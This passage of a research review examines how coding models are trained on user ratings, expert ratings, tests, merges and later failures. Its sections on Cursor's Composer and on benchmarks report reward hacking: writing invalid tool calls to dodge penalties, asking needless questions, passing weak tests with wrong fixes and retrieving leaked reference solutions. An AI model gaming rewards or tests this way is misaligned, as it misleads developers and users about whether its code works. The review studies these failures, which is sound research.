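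A direct test would compare a coding model before and after training on users' ratings. Researchers could give both versions the same precise request, adding a remark that identifies the user as a novice in half the cases, and check the resulting programs for open databases and failures on rare inputs. If novices got more of these faults only after training, the ratings would be the likely cause. The test would have to count faults rather than all differences, because a novice may need a simpler design or a plainer explanation.

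## Giving expert raters more weight

In the booking-page example, experts choose the sound version 90 percent of the time but still lose the vote because they make up only a tenth of the raters. Expert weighting would give more weight to the ratings of more competent raters. The developer estimates each rater's competence, converts the estimate into a weight, and fits the reward model to the weighted votes. The simplest version gives everyone except the experts a weight of zero.

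### How much an expert's vote must count

The other 90 percent of the raters choose the sound version only 30 percent of the time. If one expert vote counts as w ordinary votes, the two versions receive

sound: 0.1 × 0.9 × w + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.09w + 0.27

defective: 0.1 × 0.1 × w + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.01w + 0.63

The sound version wins when 0.08w is greater than 0.36, so each expert vote must count for more than 4.5 ordinary votes. With β still at 0.2, the trained model writes the sound version about 57 percent of the time if an expert vote counts for five ordinary votes, and 91 percent of the time if it counts for ten.

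More generally, suppose that a share s of the raters are experts who choose the sound version with probability e, and that the rest choose it with probability u, which is below one half. The weight must then satisfy

w > (1 − s)(1 − 2u) / (s(2e − 1))

The threshold rises quickly when experts are scarce or less reliable. If only 1 percent of raters are experts, each expert vote must count for more than 49.5 ordinary votes. If 10 percent are experts but are right only 60 percent of the time, the threshold is 18. If experts are right half the time or less, no weight helps.

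A small panel of experts can do better than a large mixed crowd. A majority of eleven raters from the mixed crowd favours the sound version only 17 percent of the time, but a majority of eleven experts voting independently would favour it more than 99.9 percent of the time.

### Credentials and agreement

The easiest way to identify experts is by their degrees, job titles or years of experience. A model developer can ask paid annotators for this information, but usually has to guess at a user's background from their account or conversations. Credentials also don't show how carefully someone reviewed the code. Andrej Karpathy is an expert programmer, but he has described clicking "Accept All" without reading the changes when he vibe codes, and a tool that gave experts more weight would give those clicks more weight too.

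A developer who knows nothing about the raters can still compare their votes. The best-known way to do so is the Dawid–Skene method, which dates from 1979 and, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), originally estimated patients' true responses from recorded answers. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, analyse a simplified version in which a single number, the probability of being right, describes each rater. When the same people have rated many pairs of pages, it can work like this:

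1. Treat the majority's choice in each pair as the provisional right answer.
2. Score each rater by the share of pairs in which she chose the provisional answer.
3. Count the votes again, giving a rater with score p a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)). A score of 0.9 earns a weight of about 2.2 and a score of 0.5 earns nothing. A score below 0.5 earns a negative weight, so the rater's vote counts against the page she chose.
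4. Replace the provisional answers with the new winners, and repeat from step 2 until nothing changes.

The actual algorithm keeps a probability for each answer instead of declaring a winner, but the logic is the same.

The method works well when errors are random. Non-experts who guess agree with the provisional answers only slightly more than half the time, while experts agree more often. The experts therefore gain weight, which improves the answers and raises the experts' scores again. Gao and Zhou construct a case in which most of the crowd guesses, and show that majority voting fails there while the Dawid–Skene method's error shrinks exponentially as the crowd grows. *Graph Mining Meets Crowdsourcing* (2019) also considers a few experts outnumbered by non-experts who answer at random.

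### When most raters make the same mistake

Suppose 10 experts and 90 other people rate many pairs of pages in which the nicer-looking page is the defective one. The majority chooses the defective page in almost every pair, so step 1 records it as the right answer. In step 2, the experts agree with the recorded answers 10 percent of the time, and everyone else 70 percent. Step 3 then gives the experts a negative weight, so their votes count as evidence for the page they rejected, and further rounds don't change this.

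The votes alone cannot correct this. Gao and Zhou point out that reversing all the answers and replacing every rater's score p with 1 − p fits the votes equally well. To choose between the two solutions, they assume that raters are right more than half the time on average. In this example the raters are right only 36 percent of the time, so the assumption selects the wrong solution, even if the algorithm first finds the right one.

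Real data would also include pairs in which the nicer-looking page is sound. Suppose again that this is true of 80 percent of pairs and that non-experts pick the nicer-looking page 70 percent of the time, which makes them right in 62 percent of cases. The assumption that raters are right more than half the time on average now holds, but the method still fails because the majority picks the nicer-looking page in nearly every pair. Experts agree with the majority about 74 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and non-experts about 70 percent. An expert's vote therefore counts for about 1.2 ordinary votes, far below the 4.5 needed in the pairs where the nicer-looking page is defective.

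*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the Dawid–Skene method assumes raters' errors are independent given the right answer. Shop owners who all favor a tidy calendar make errors on the same pairs, and the method overestimates their accuracy because they agree.

### Test items with known answers

A developer can score raters against the truth instead of the majority by including some pairs of code samples whose right answer is already known from thorough testing or careful expert examination. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) derive two requirements for such items: the answer should be highly certain, and the item should look like an ordinary one. In their test with paid annotators recruited online, these items revealed the annotators' behaviour better than a traditional attention check did.

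That study is mainly about effort. It models annotators who could do the job but may choose to work carelessly, and it pays a bonus to those who pass the test. A bonus would not help the shop owner much, because however hard she tried, she might still not know that a stranger can open her customer list. The test can measure her competence only if it includes faults of that kind.

An ordinary selection of test items may contain too few pairs in which the nicer-looking page is defective and the other is sound. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports a rule of thumb that the number of test items should equal the square root of the number of ratings a worker provides. Someone who rates 400 pairs would get 20 test items. If these had the same mix as the other pairs, only four would be of this kind, and a rater who always picked the nicer-looking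 page would score 80 percent. The developer should therefore include more such pairs. The pool of test items also has to be large, because workers recognise and flag repeated items.

Weights based on a rater's average accuracy can be misleading, even when that average is measured perfectly. If experts are right 90 percent of the time and owners 62 percent, the formula in step 3 gives them weights of 2.20 and 0.49. Each expert's vote then counts as much as about 4.49 owners' votes, just short of the 4.5 needed. It is a coincidence that the two figures are so close, but the 62 percent average doesn't show that owners are right only 30 percent of the time on the pairs where experts are most needed. Scoring raters separately on appearance, correctness and security would avoid this problem, but would require more test items for each rater.

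Test items suit annotators better than users. A developer can show an annotator a page with a planted fault, but planting one in the shop owner's real booking page would put her customers' data at risk. Testing her would require a separate exercise, which few people using a product for their own purposes would bother to do.

### Choosing whom to ask

Instead of weighting ratings afterwards, a developer can send each comparison to the person best placed to judge it. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, set out this task formally. Their model adds a competence term, c, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

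P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−c(A, B) × (r(A) − r(B))))

When c is zero, the rater is guessing. As c grows, she becomes more likely to choose the option with the higher true reward. Because c depends on the two options as well as on the rater, a database specialist can have a high c for comparisons about access rules and a low one for comparisons about page layout. The training system cannot observe c, so it has to infer which raters are reliable on which comparisons.

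Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested the idea on two standard control problems with four simulated teachers, each competent in a different region of the task. Always asking the most competent teacher, instead of picking one at random for each comparison, raised the final average reward from 396 to 756 for balancing a pole on a cart and from 259 to 890 for making a two-legged figure walk. The walking result is more convincing because the pole-balancing results varied widely over only five runs.

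No teacher was competent to judge some of the comparisons. Comparing two similar behaviours made such cases less likely, which helped slightly in the walking task but hurt in the pole-balancing task, possibly because the system learned little from those comparisons. The same problem may arise with code, since a booking page may combine a payment system, a database and a calendar, and one expert may know only one of them.

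The experiment shows what a developer could gain by knowing everyone's competence, though Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that nobody knows this about real people. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) similarly reports that, in a simulated conference-recommendation task, a system consistently earned more reward when it could choose its teacher than when it was given a random one. In the 2022 experiment, c never falls below zero, so an incompetent teacher can do no worse than guess. A shop owner who prefers the defective page has a negative c for that comparison, so asking the wrong person could do more damage than it does in these simulations.

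### How well experts judge code

The running example assumes that experts are right 90 percent of the time. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) measured how often real developers are right. Nearly all of its 18 developers had more than two years of programming experience, and two thirds had computer science degrees. They compared pairs of short programs, one of which was known to be better. Tests showed which program was correct, a count of processor instructions showed which was faster, and an automatic security analyser showed which was safer. Three developers judged each pair, and the majority's answer counted. A tie earned half a point.

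| Property | Accuracy of three developers | Average time per judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 84.9% | 6.8 minutes |
| Efficiency | 74.9% | about 9 minutes |
| Security | 59.7% | about 9 minutes |

These results are from 2024, but they concern people, so they are probably less outdated than the paper's results for AI judges. The developers did much better on correctness than any model available at the time, but little better than chance on security.

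The security result arose because the developers, like the shop owner, mostly did not notice what made one program safer. They called 73.9 percent of the pairs equally secure. When they did see a difference, they were right about 87 percent of the time (calculated from the scoring rule), so they had no shared preference for unsafe code.

The figure may somewhat understate the developers' accuracy, because the analyser flags code that matches known dangerous patterns, and a developer might reasonably judge some of those patterns harmless in context. But none of the developers reported low confidence on any property, and they were "very" confident more often about security than about efficiency, even though they judged efficiency more accurately. Weighting ratings by the raters' stated confidence would therefore do little to protect against mistaken security ratings.

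The threshold of 4.5 would rise to about 18.6 if experts recognised the sound booking page only as often as these panels recognised the safer program, with ties counted as half a vote for each side. Another limit is that training a model against a weak check can make its wrong programs harder for experts to catch, as it did for the experienced students who judged programs for Wen and colleagues.

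### Experts' beliefs about their own productivity

Experts can also be wrong about whether an AI tool has helped them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in large software projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

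Tasks took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and after the study they still believed that it had cut their time by 20 percent. The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2 to 39 percent, so its size is uncertain, but even a 2 percent slowdown would contradict what the developers believed.

The trial tested whether the developers could judge how AI affected their speed, not whether they could judge code. Other developers usually reviewed the finished work, and Becker and colleagues write that code accepted into these projects rarely contained mistakes. Judging the effect on speed was hard because nobody could do the same task both with and without AI and compare. A thumbs-up for a coding assistant often rests on a similar impression that the tool saved time or made the work easier, so these ratings can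 be misleading even when they come from people with more than a decade of experience.

The slowdown itself is probably out of date. In February, METR (2026) described a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and used newer tools. AI reduced the time taken by an estimated 18 percent for the ten developers who returned (interval from a 38 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase) and by 4 percent for 47 new developers (interval from a 15 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase). METR thinks the true gain is likely to be larger, because some developers refused to take part to avoid working without AI, and 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It considers the data very weak evidence of how much the speedup has grown.

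It is less clear whether experts still overestimate their gains. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) ran from February to April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR knew of only one study that had compared beliefs with measurements in the same people, its own trial from early 2025. In a reanalysis titled *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated a 12 percent speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6 percent overall. This suggests that developers could tell to some extent where AI would help, even if they misjudged how much.

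### What expert judgement costs, and what it leaves out

Careful expert ratings are slow. In the study of 18 developers, each judgement took 7.8 minutes on average, so three people spent 23.4 minutes on a pair. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues estimated the cost at about $6.10 per pair, based on California's minimum wage, which is far below what experienced programmers earn. At that rate, a million comparisons, the number of examples in Meta's set of user reactions, would cost $6.1 million and take 390,000 hours, which is roughly a year of full-time work for 200 people.

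A large AI company could afford that bill, even at several times the wage, and could reduce it by asking experts only about pairs where the better-looking code is likely to be less sound. The time of people with the right speciality is scarce, because few people can spot a missing access policy and those who can have other work. The results for correctness and security show that "expert" is too broad a label.

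The experts' other work may already be suffering. *Vibe Coding: Practice, Performance, Productivity, and Risk*, a research review from August 2026, cites data on 22,000 developers collected by Faros AI, a company that sells software for monitoring engineering teams. Individual developers were getting more done with AI, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains. The data come from a vendor and do not show that reviewers became less careful. They do suggest that a company cannot assume its experts have 8 minutes for each rating, and an expert who spends only half a minute on a page will learn roughly what the shop owner learns.

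An expert given more time still would not know what the user wanted, or that the repair shop closes on Mondays. The study of 18 developers also recorded which of two answers people would use for each of 309 separate programming tasks. After the team removed ties and pairs with conflicting preferences, only 145 pairs remained, so even developers reading the same request often did not share a preference.

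Expert weighting can make this problem worse because it increases experts' influence over everything they vote on. If experts make up 10 percent of the raters and each expert vote counts as ten ordinary votes, the experts hold about 53 percent of the total voting weight. With a weight large enough to protect the customer list comfortably, they could also outvote all the shop owners together on the colour of the calendar.

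### Experts for the code, users for the fit

A developer can avoid this by asking users to rate how well a program suits their purpose and experts to rate the code. The developer would then train a separate reward model on each set of ratings and add the models' scores, much as the Meta team combined its user signal with models for helpfulness and safety.

This arrangement prevents users from outweighing experts simply by providing more ratings. Suppose that users prefer the defective booking page by 70 to 30 and experts prefer the sound one by 90 to 10. The defective page then scores 0.85 higher on fit, and the sound page scores 2.20 higher on code. With equal weights, the sound page leads by 1.35, and at β = 0.2 the trained model writes it about 99.9 percent of the time. The result is the same whether experts provide a tenth of the ratings or a thousandth, as long as they provide enough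 to train their own reward model.

If experts recognised the safer code only as often as the panels in the 2024 study did, the code score would need more than twice the weight of the fit score. For access rules, the developer would do better to hire security specialists than to give general programmers' ratings more weight.

Adding scores also allows an attractive page to score high enough for fit to make up for an exposed customer list, which the shop owner would never knowingly accept. A stricter rule would give a page credit for fit only if its code score from the experts' model passed a minimum. The owner's preferences would then determine the choice among the pages that passed.

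The stricter rule depends heavily on the experts' reward model, because any kind of faulty page that model accepts can become more common during training. Nobody appears to have tested whether training on divided ratings produces a safer coding model than training on pooled ratings. Still, the case for dividing ratings is stronger than the case for a single weighted vote, because dividing them uses each group's judgement where that group has relevant knowledge.

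Some decisions need judgment from both groups. Suppose the owner wants customers to see one another's appointments so that they can swap times. An expert can tell her that this would reveal who is coming to the shop and when. Whether the convenience is worth the loss of privacy depends on her customers, so the expert should explain the risk before she rates the page.

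## Outcomes in place of opinions: kept edits, tests and later failures

Expert ratings are still opinions, and careful ones are slow and expensive. A developer can instead train on an outcome-based signal: whether the code passes tests, whether people keep or undo it, and whether it later fails.

These signals depend on people's competence to different degrees. Whether the repair-shop owner keeps a booking page depends almost entirely on what she notices about it. An automatic test gives the same result no matter who owns the page, but somebody competent has to write it. A break-in can happen whether or not she can read code, but it affects training only if somebody discovers it and traces it to a particular change.

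### Accepted suggestions

Cursor's Tab feature uses one of the simplest behavioural rewards. As a programmer types, a model predicts the next edit and may display it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company trained the model on these choices. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

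0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore raises the model's expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

According to Cursor, the retrained model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If both models had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, users accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The higher acceptance rate came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected. Users benefit from fewer interruptions, but this is not evidence that the accepted code got better.

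Acceptance also depends on the programmer. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that personal coding habits and project-specific preferences, along with properties of the code itself, help distinguish accepted suggestions from rejected ones. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) examined acceptance as a reward for choosing which suggestion to display, and showed that the reward can favor partial completions over complete pieces of code. This is probably because a short fragment gives a programmer less to object to.

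### Kept edits and the training of Composer

Composer, Cursor's model for larger requests, is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits a project over many steps. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains it on users' reactions. Cursor releases a version, records how users respond, converts the responses into rewards and adjusts the model's parameters. It then tests the new version on its own evaluations and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can receive several versions in a day.

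Most training of coding agents takes place in simulated projects. Cursor also trains on real use because, it says, a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it. In a live comparison involving Composer 1.5, the company found that the model's edits persisted in users' code 2.28 percent more, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13 percent less, and responses arrived 10.3 percent faster. These are Cursor's own figures, and its post doesn't give margins of error or specify how long an edit had to last to count as persisting.

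Composer also learned to avoid penalties without doing better work. The model opens files and runs commands by writing tool calls, which are instructions in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those attempts from being penalized. At another point, it began to ask needless questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor then counted invalid tool calls as failures and changed the reward for edits.

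### Whether users expose the tricks

Jackson and colleagues argue that real use exposes tricks that a simulation would miss, and that each attempt to cheat reveals a flaw in the reward. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but people with work to finish are less forgiving.

Their own examples only partly support this. The needless questions may well have annoyed users, but the reward Cursor built from users' reactions had encouraged those questions. Cursor caught the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code.

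The argument also assumes that users can see when something is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people like the shop owner keep 95 percent of the booking pages that expose the customer list and 85 percent of the sound ones, because some of them remove the login that protects the list. A page earns 1 if the user keeps it and 0 otherwise. With β at 0.2, training multiplies the odds of a faulty page by

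exp((0.95 − 0.85) / 0.2) ≈ 1.65

If the model starts out exposing the list in 30 percent of its pages, it ends up exposing it in 41 percent. Nobody complains, because the owners never see the fault.

Users who read the code can reverse this. If they keep 85 percent of the sound pages but only 40 percent of the faulty ones, and the model learns from them alone, the share of faulty pages falls to about 4 percent. In a mixed group, sound pages receive a higher average reward than faulty ones once more than 18 percent of users read the code. Cursor's argument may therefore hold even for the shop owner, if enough other users read their code and the model cannot tell her apart from them. If her messages show that she will not read the code, the readers' reactions may no longer protect her, just as the well-behaved majority in the experiment by Williams and colleagues did not protect exploitable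 users.

Records of real sessions give some reason to worry. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions that open-source developers agreed to share. It classes a session as vibe coding if the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the code that the developer committed, meaning saved to the project's history. Developers committed 65.0 percent of the agent's lines in those sessions, compared with 55.9 percent in sessions where the developer and the agent both wrote code.

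According to an automatic scanner, the vibe-coded commits also introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code people wrote themselves, and 3.2 times as many as jointly written code. A reward for kept lines would therefore have favoured the sessions with more security warnings. Baumann and colleagues caution that developers may have kept more code because it suited them better or because they checked it less. The sessions also involved different tasks, and the scanner can raise false alarms. Non-programmers would probably discard even less code for security reasons than the developers in the study did.

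Follow-up messages contain information that a kept edit does not. Not counting interruptions, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7 percent of turns, which makes these reactions far more common than the hearts in Meta's chatbot data. The shop owner can report that a booking has disappeared without any technical training. A model trained on her complaints can learn to avoid that failure, but she will not complain about a list she does not know is open.

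### Training on automatic tests

Automatic tests let a developer score code without asking for anyone's opinion. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a task several times in a copy of a software project. The developer's system runs tests on each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the ones that passed.

Building enough tasks takes a lot of work. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one method, in which an agent takes a working project with many tests and deletes a feature while keeping the rest functional. The model in training must then rebuild the feature, and the original tests determine its reward. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2.

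Tests can make the reward depend on a property that the shop owner cannot see. A test could request the customer list without logging in and pass only if the page blocks the request. If passing pages get a reward of 1 and failing pages get 0, then at β = 0.2 training multiplies the odds of an exposed list by e^(−5), and the share of faulty pages falls from 30 percent to about 0.3 percent. Correctness rose in the all-tests run by Wen and colleagues, which gives this approach some experimental support.

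Without a test for the list, however, the reward is the same whether or not the list is open. The shop owner's page also comes with no tests, so somebody has to decide what it should do before writing any. No test can determine, for example, whether older customers should have to create an account. Real requests leave much of this unspecified. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a median task description length of 390 characters for the company's own evaluation, which is drawn from its engineers' sessions, compared with medians of 1,185 to 3,055 for the public benchmarks it examined.

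Tests that check whether code works also don't measure how readable it is. Cursor therefore gives Composer 2 extra rewards for coding style and communication, and penalises long or laborious attempts at easy tasks. When the company noticed during training that the model had started leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using only the terminal, it added further rewards to discourage these habits. Choosing these rewards again requires an expert's opinion about good code, but the expert can give that opinion once and apply it to many programs.

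### Passing without solving the task

If the tests have a gap, a faulty program can pass them and earn the full reward, just as it can pass the shop owner's single test booking. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for such gaps in 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real software faults. In 28.5 percent of them, a change he had confirmed to be wrong passed every test. He found the same weakness in 5 of 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection built for training. These samples are small, and the true rate for SWE-bench Verified could plausibly be anywhere between about 18 and 42 percent.

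Rajan also compared 134 sets of results that developers had submitted to the benchmark. Among tasks that people had rated equally difficult, models passed the weakly tested ones 14 percentage points more often. Some of those passing solutions may be wrong. The weakly tested tasks may also have been easier in ways that the difficulty ratings did not record.

Models can also obtain the expected answer without working it out. While training Composer 2.5, Cursor used automatic monitoring to detect increasingly sophisticated workarounds of this kind. A model from another developer, Poolside, gained about 20 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, over a single weekend. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* explains that the jump looked suspicious because other benchmarks did not show it, and that the model had found reference solutions left in the test environment.

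The problem affects strong recent models too. Naman Jain of Cursor reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that 63 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro came from retrieving the known fix. Cursor competes with the model's maker, but the model's scores also dropped sharply when Cursor cut off access to the answers. The audit concerned evaluation, where a false pass only inflates a score, whereas in training it rewards the shortcut. Learning to search for existing answers doesn't help a model build the shop owner's page, because nobody has published the solution.

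Developers can correct a test more easily than they can correct a rater's judgment. Once somebody finds a fault that the test misses, the developer can add a check for it and run the test again on every earlier program. But the shop owner's old ratings stay the same, even if she later learns what to look for.

### When the tests themselves are wrong

Tests can reject correct code as well as accept wrong code. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects, and three experts checked each one before OpenAI released the set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description for 59.4 percent of the 138.

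In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. For example, one set of tests loaded a function by a name that the description didn't give, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked extra features that the task had not requested. OpenAI had picked problems that its model often failed, so the 59.4 percent does not apply to the whole benchmark. If every other problem were sound, the faulty ones would make up about 16 percent of the benchmark's 500 problems.

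The audit also found that every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original solutions or problem texts from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation within months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimates that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken.

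Two reviews led to that estimate. In one, AI agents investigated suspicious tasks and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4 percent). In the other, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and marked 249 as broken (34.1 percent). The engineers cited low test coverage more than twice as often as the agents did (9.4 percent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 percent). Even people who can see the task, the tests and a reference solution can disagree about what a test fails to check.

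If a test is so strict that every attempt fails, a training method that compares attempts at the same task has nothing to reinforce, and the developer mainly wastes computing power. If some attempts happen to use the expected name, training rewards a lucky guess. A test that accepts an incomplete solution is more harmful because it rewards the fault directly. OpenAI's audits cover public benchmarks, so they do not show how common either error is in companies' private training tasks.

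### Tests and the judgement of maintainers

Code that passes sound tests can still be unacceptable to the people who maintain it. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed sets of changes). The tasks came from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, and 265 of the pull requests had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

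METR estimates that maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests. This estimate allows for the maintainers' own inconsistency, which METR measured by having them review human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68 percent of those. After this adjustment, the models' rate of acceptable solutions was still 24 percentage points lower than their score on the tests. The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes included poor style, damage to other parts of the project and failure to fix the original problem.

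METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, because they had only one attempt and none of the feedback that human contributors normally receive. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which later models have surpassed. The maintainers also lacked their usual automatic checks. The result mainly suggests that training only on such tests does not penalize many faults that matter to maintainers.

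METR found little sign that tests were too strict. Its maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests for 27 problems and would have accepted a change for only one of those problems. OpenAI's much higher figure came from problems that a strong model repeatedly failed, which are more likely to have faulty tests. OpenAI's reviewers also asked whether tests would reject working code, while METR's maintainers could reject working code for its style.

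### Merges, reverts and shrinking review

Merging is a natural reward for code because it records a decision about a real project. In professional teams, that decision has usually involved a reviewer as well as the person who wrote the change. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, come later and can reveal faults that the reviewer missed.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90 percent of them as AI-authored.

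The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Yet the merge rate fell only slightly, from 91 to 85 percent, and reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before.

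He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair. They add that merge and revert rates miss defects, incidents and poor maintainability. People can revert a change only after noticing a problem, so if they read less of the code, the revert rate could stay low even if faults became more common. Growth in pull requests also lowers the rate. In an estimate comparing each developer's output with and without AI, developers made 1.4 times as many reverts with AI, but 1.8 times as many pull requests overall.

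A developer who trains on merges should record who or what approved each one. Late in the study, the company began merging some pull requests after only automatic review and approval. These merges reflect one program's assessment of another program's code. They may still be useful, but they don't add a human reviewer's knowledge to the training data.

The number of merged pull requests had also become a target for the staff, who could have raised it by splitting their work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues found little sign of this, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines. They also found that spending per pull request on one AI coding tool, Claude Code, rose more than tenfold. A count of merges doesn't include this cost, but a developer can measure it immediately and include it in the reward. The cost of running the finished program is harder to include because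 it may not show until much later.

### Delay and blame

Later events are useful only if a developer can connect them to the code that caused them. Suppose a booking page stops working after a coding agent has changed it twelve times. The cause may be the fourth change, an interaction between the fourth and ninth, or a database company's new settings. Penalising all twelve changes would discourage a lot of sound code.

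Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, when they trained an evaluator on real sessions with the coding agent OpenHands. They split the conversations into 151,837 segments, each running from a user's request to the agent's report that it had finished. Only 6 percent of the segments had a known merge result. Several conversations could contribute to one pull request, and users sometimes repaired the agent's work before merging it, so bad code could be credited with a successful merge.

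The team therefore also calculated how much of each segment's code survived:

survival = lines still present in the final merged version / lines the segment added or changed

This was possible for only 4 percent of the segments, but an evaluator trained on survival distinguished good outcomes from bad ones more consistently than one trained on merges. Wang and colleagues also tried evaluators trained only on benchmark results. These performed about as well as guessing on real outcomes, so success on tests may be a poor substitute for evidence of what people keep.

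Survival shows which lines were at fault more precisely than a merge does, but it counts every line equally, however serious the fault. If the agent writes 200 lines and a reviewer corrects the one line that exposes the customer list, survival is still 99.5 percent. A harmless style change that replaces half the lines reduces it to 50 percent.

How long code survives unmodified is just as hard to interpret. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines in 215 open-source projects and found that people did not modify agents' code sooner than human code in the same projects. With each pull request weighted equally, they modified agents' code at a rate about 17 percent lower than human code. Such results depend heavily on the method of counting. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), a follow-up by the same team, found that including third-party code copied into the projects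 raised the share of modified human lines from 30.1 to 50.3 percent.

Corrections accounted for only 35.6 percent of the changes to agents' code and 32.5 percent of the changes to human code. People rewrite good code to add features, and they may leave bad code alone because nobody uses it or because they are afraid of breaking it. How long code survives is therefore a loose measure of its quality, even when experts maintain the project.

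Delay is another problem. If a fault takes six months to appear, a company that releases a version every five hours may have released more than 800 newer versions in the meantime. It can still use the old example, but the current model may no longer write such code. Jackson and colleagues prefer data from the version they are training, because older data makes training harder and increases the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Composer usually receives its feedback within an hour, which is convenient for training but too soon for most security failures to appear.

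### Failures that nobody notices

Some failures produce no signal. A stranger can copy the customer list without changing it, and the shop owner's calendar will look the same the next morning. A researcher found the flaw in Lovable's applications by looking for it, not because it had caused problems for the people who built them.

Even a severe penalty has little effect if discovery is rare. In the earlier example, owners kept faulty pages 10 percentage points more often than sound ones, which gave the fault an advantage of 0.10 in average reward. Suppose that the developer deducts 1 whenever somebody reports an exposed list, but that only 2 percent of exposed lists ever lead to a report. The average deduction is 0.02, and training still favours the fault. The deduction would have to exceed

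0.10 / 0.02 = 5

to reverse this. If only one exposed list in a thousand led to a report, it would have to exceed 100. Such rare and heavy penalties would make training erratic, since the result would depend on which few cases somebody happened to find.

A developer can run a security scanner on every program within minutes, as Baumann and colleagues did on developers' commits, and deduct reward for each warning without waiting for a break-in. But scanners mainly detect patterns their makers have described. A scanner that reads only the booking page's code may not detect that the database lacks an access rule, and a model could learn to write the same flaw in a form that raises no warning.

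### Showing the consequences before asking for a rating

A developer who cannot wait for real outcomes can try to simulate them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) observe in *RLHS* that someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out. The advice influences that prediction, so a model can earn a high rating by making the user too optimistic. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the evaluator sees a simulated outcome before rating the advice.

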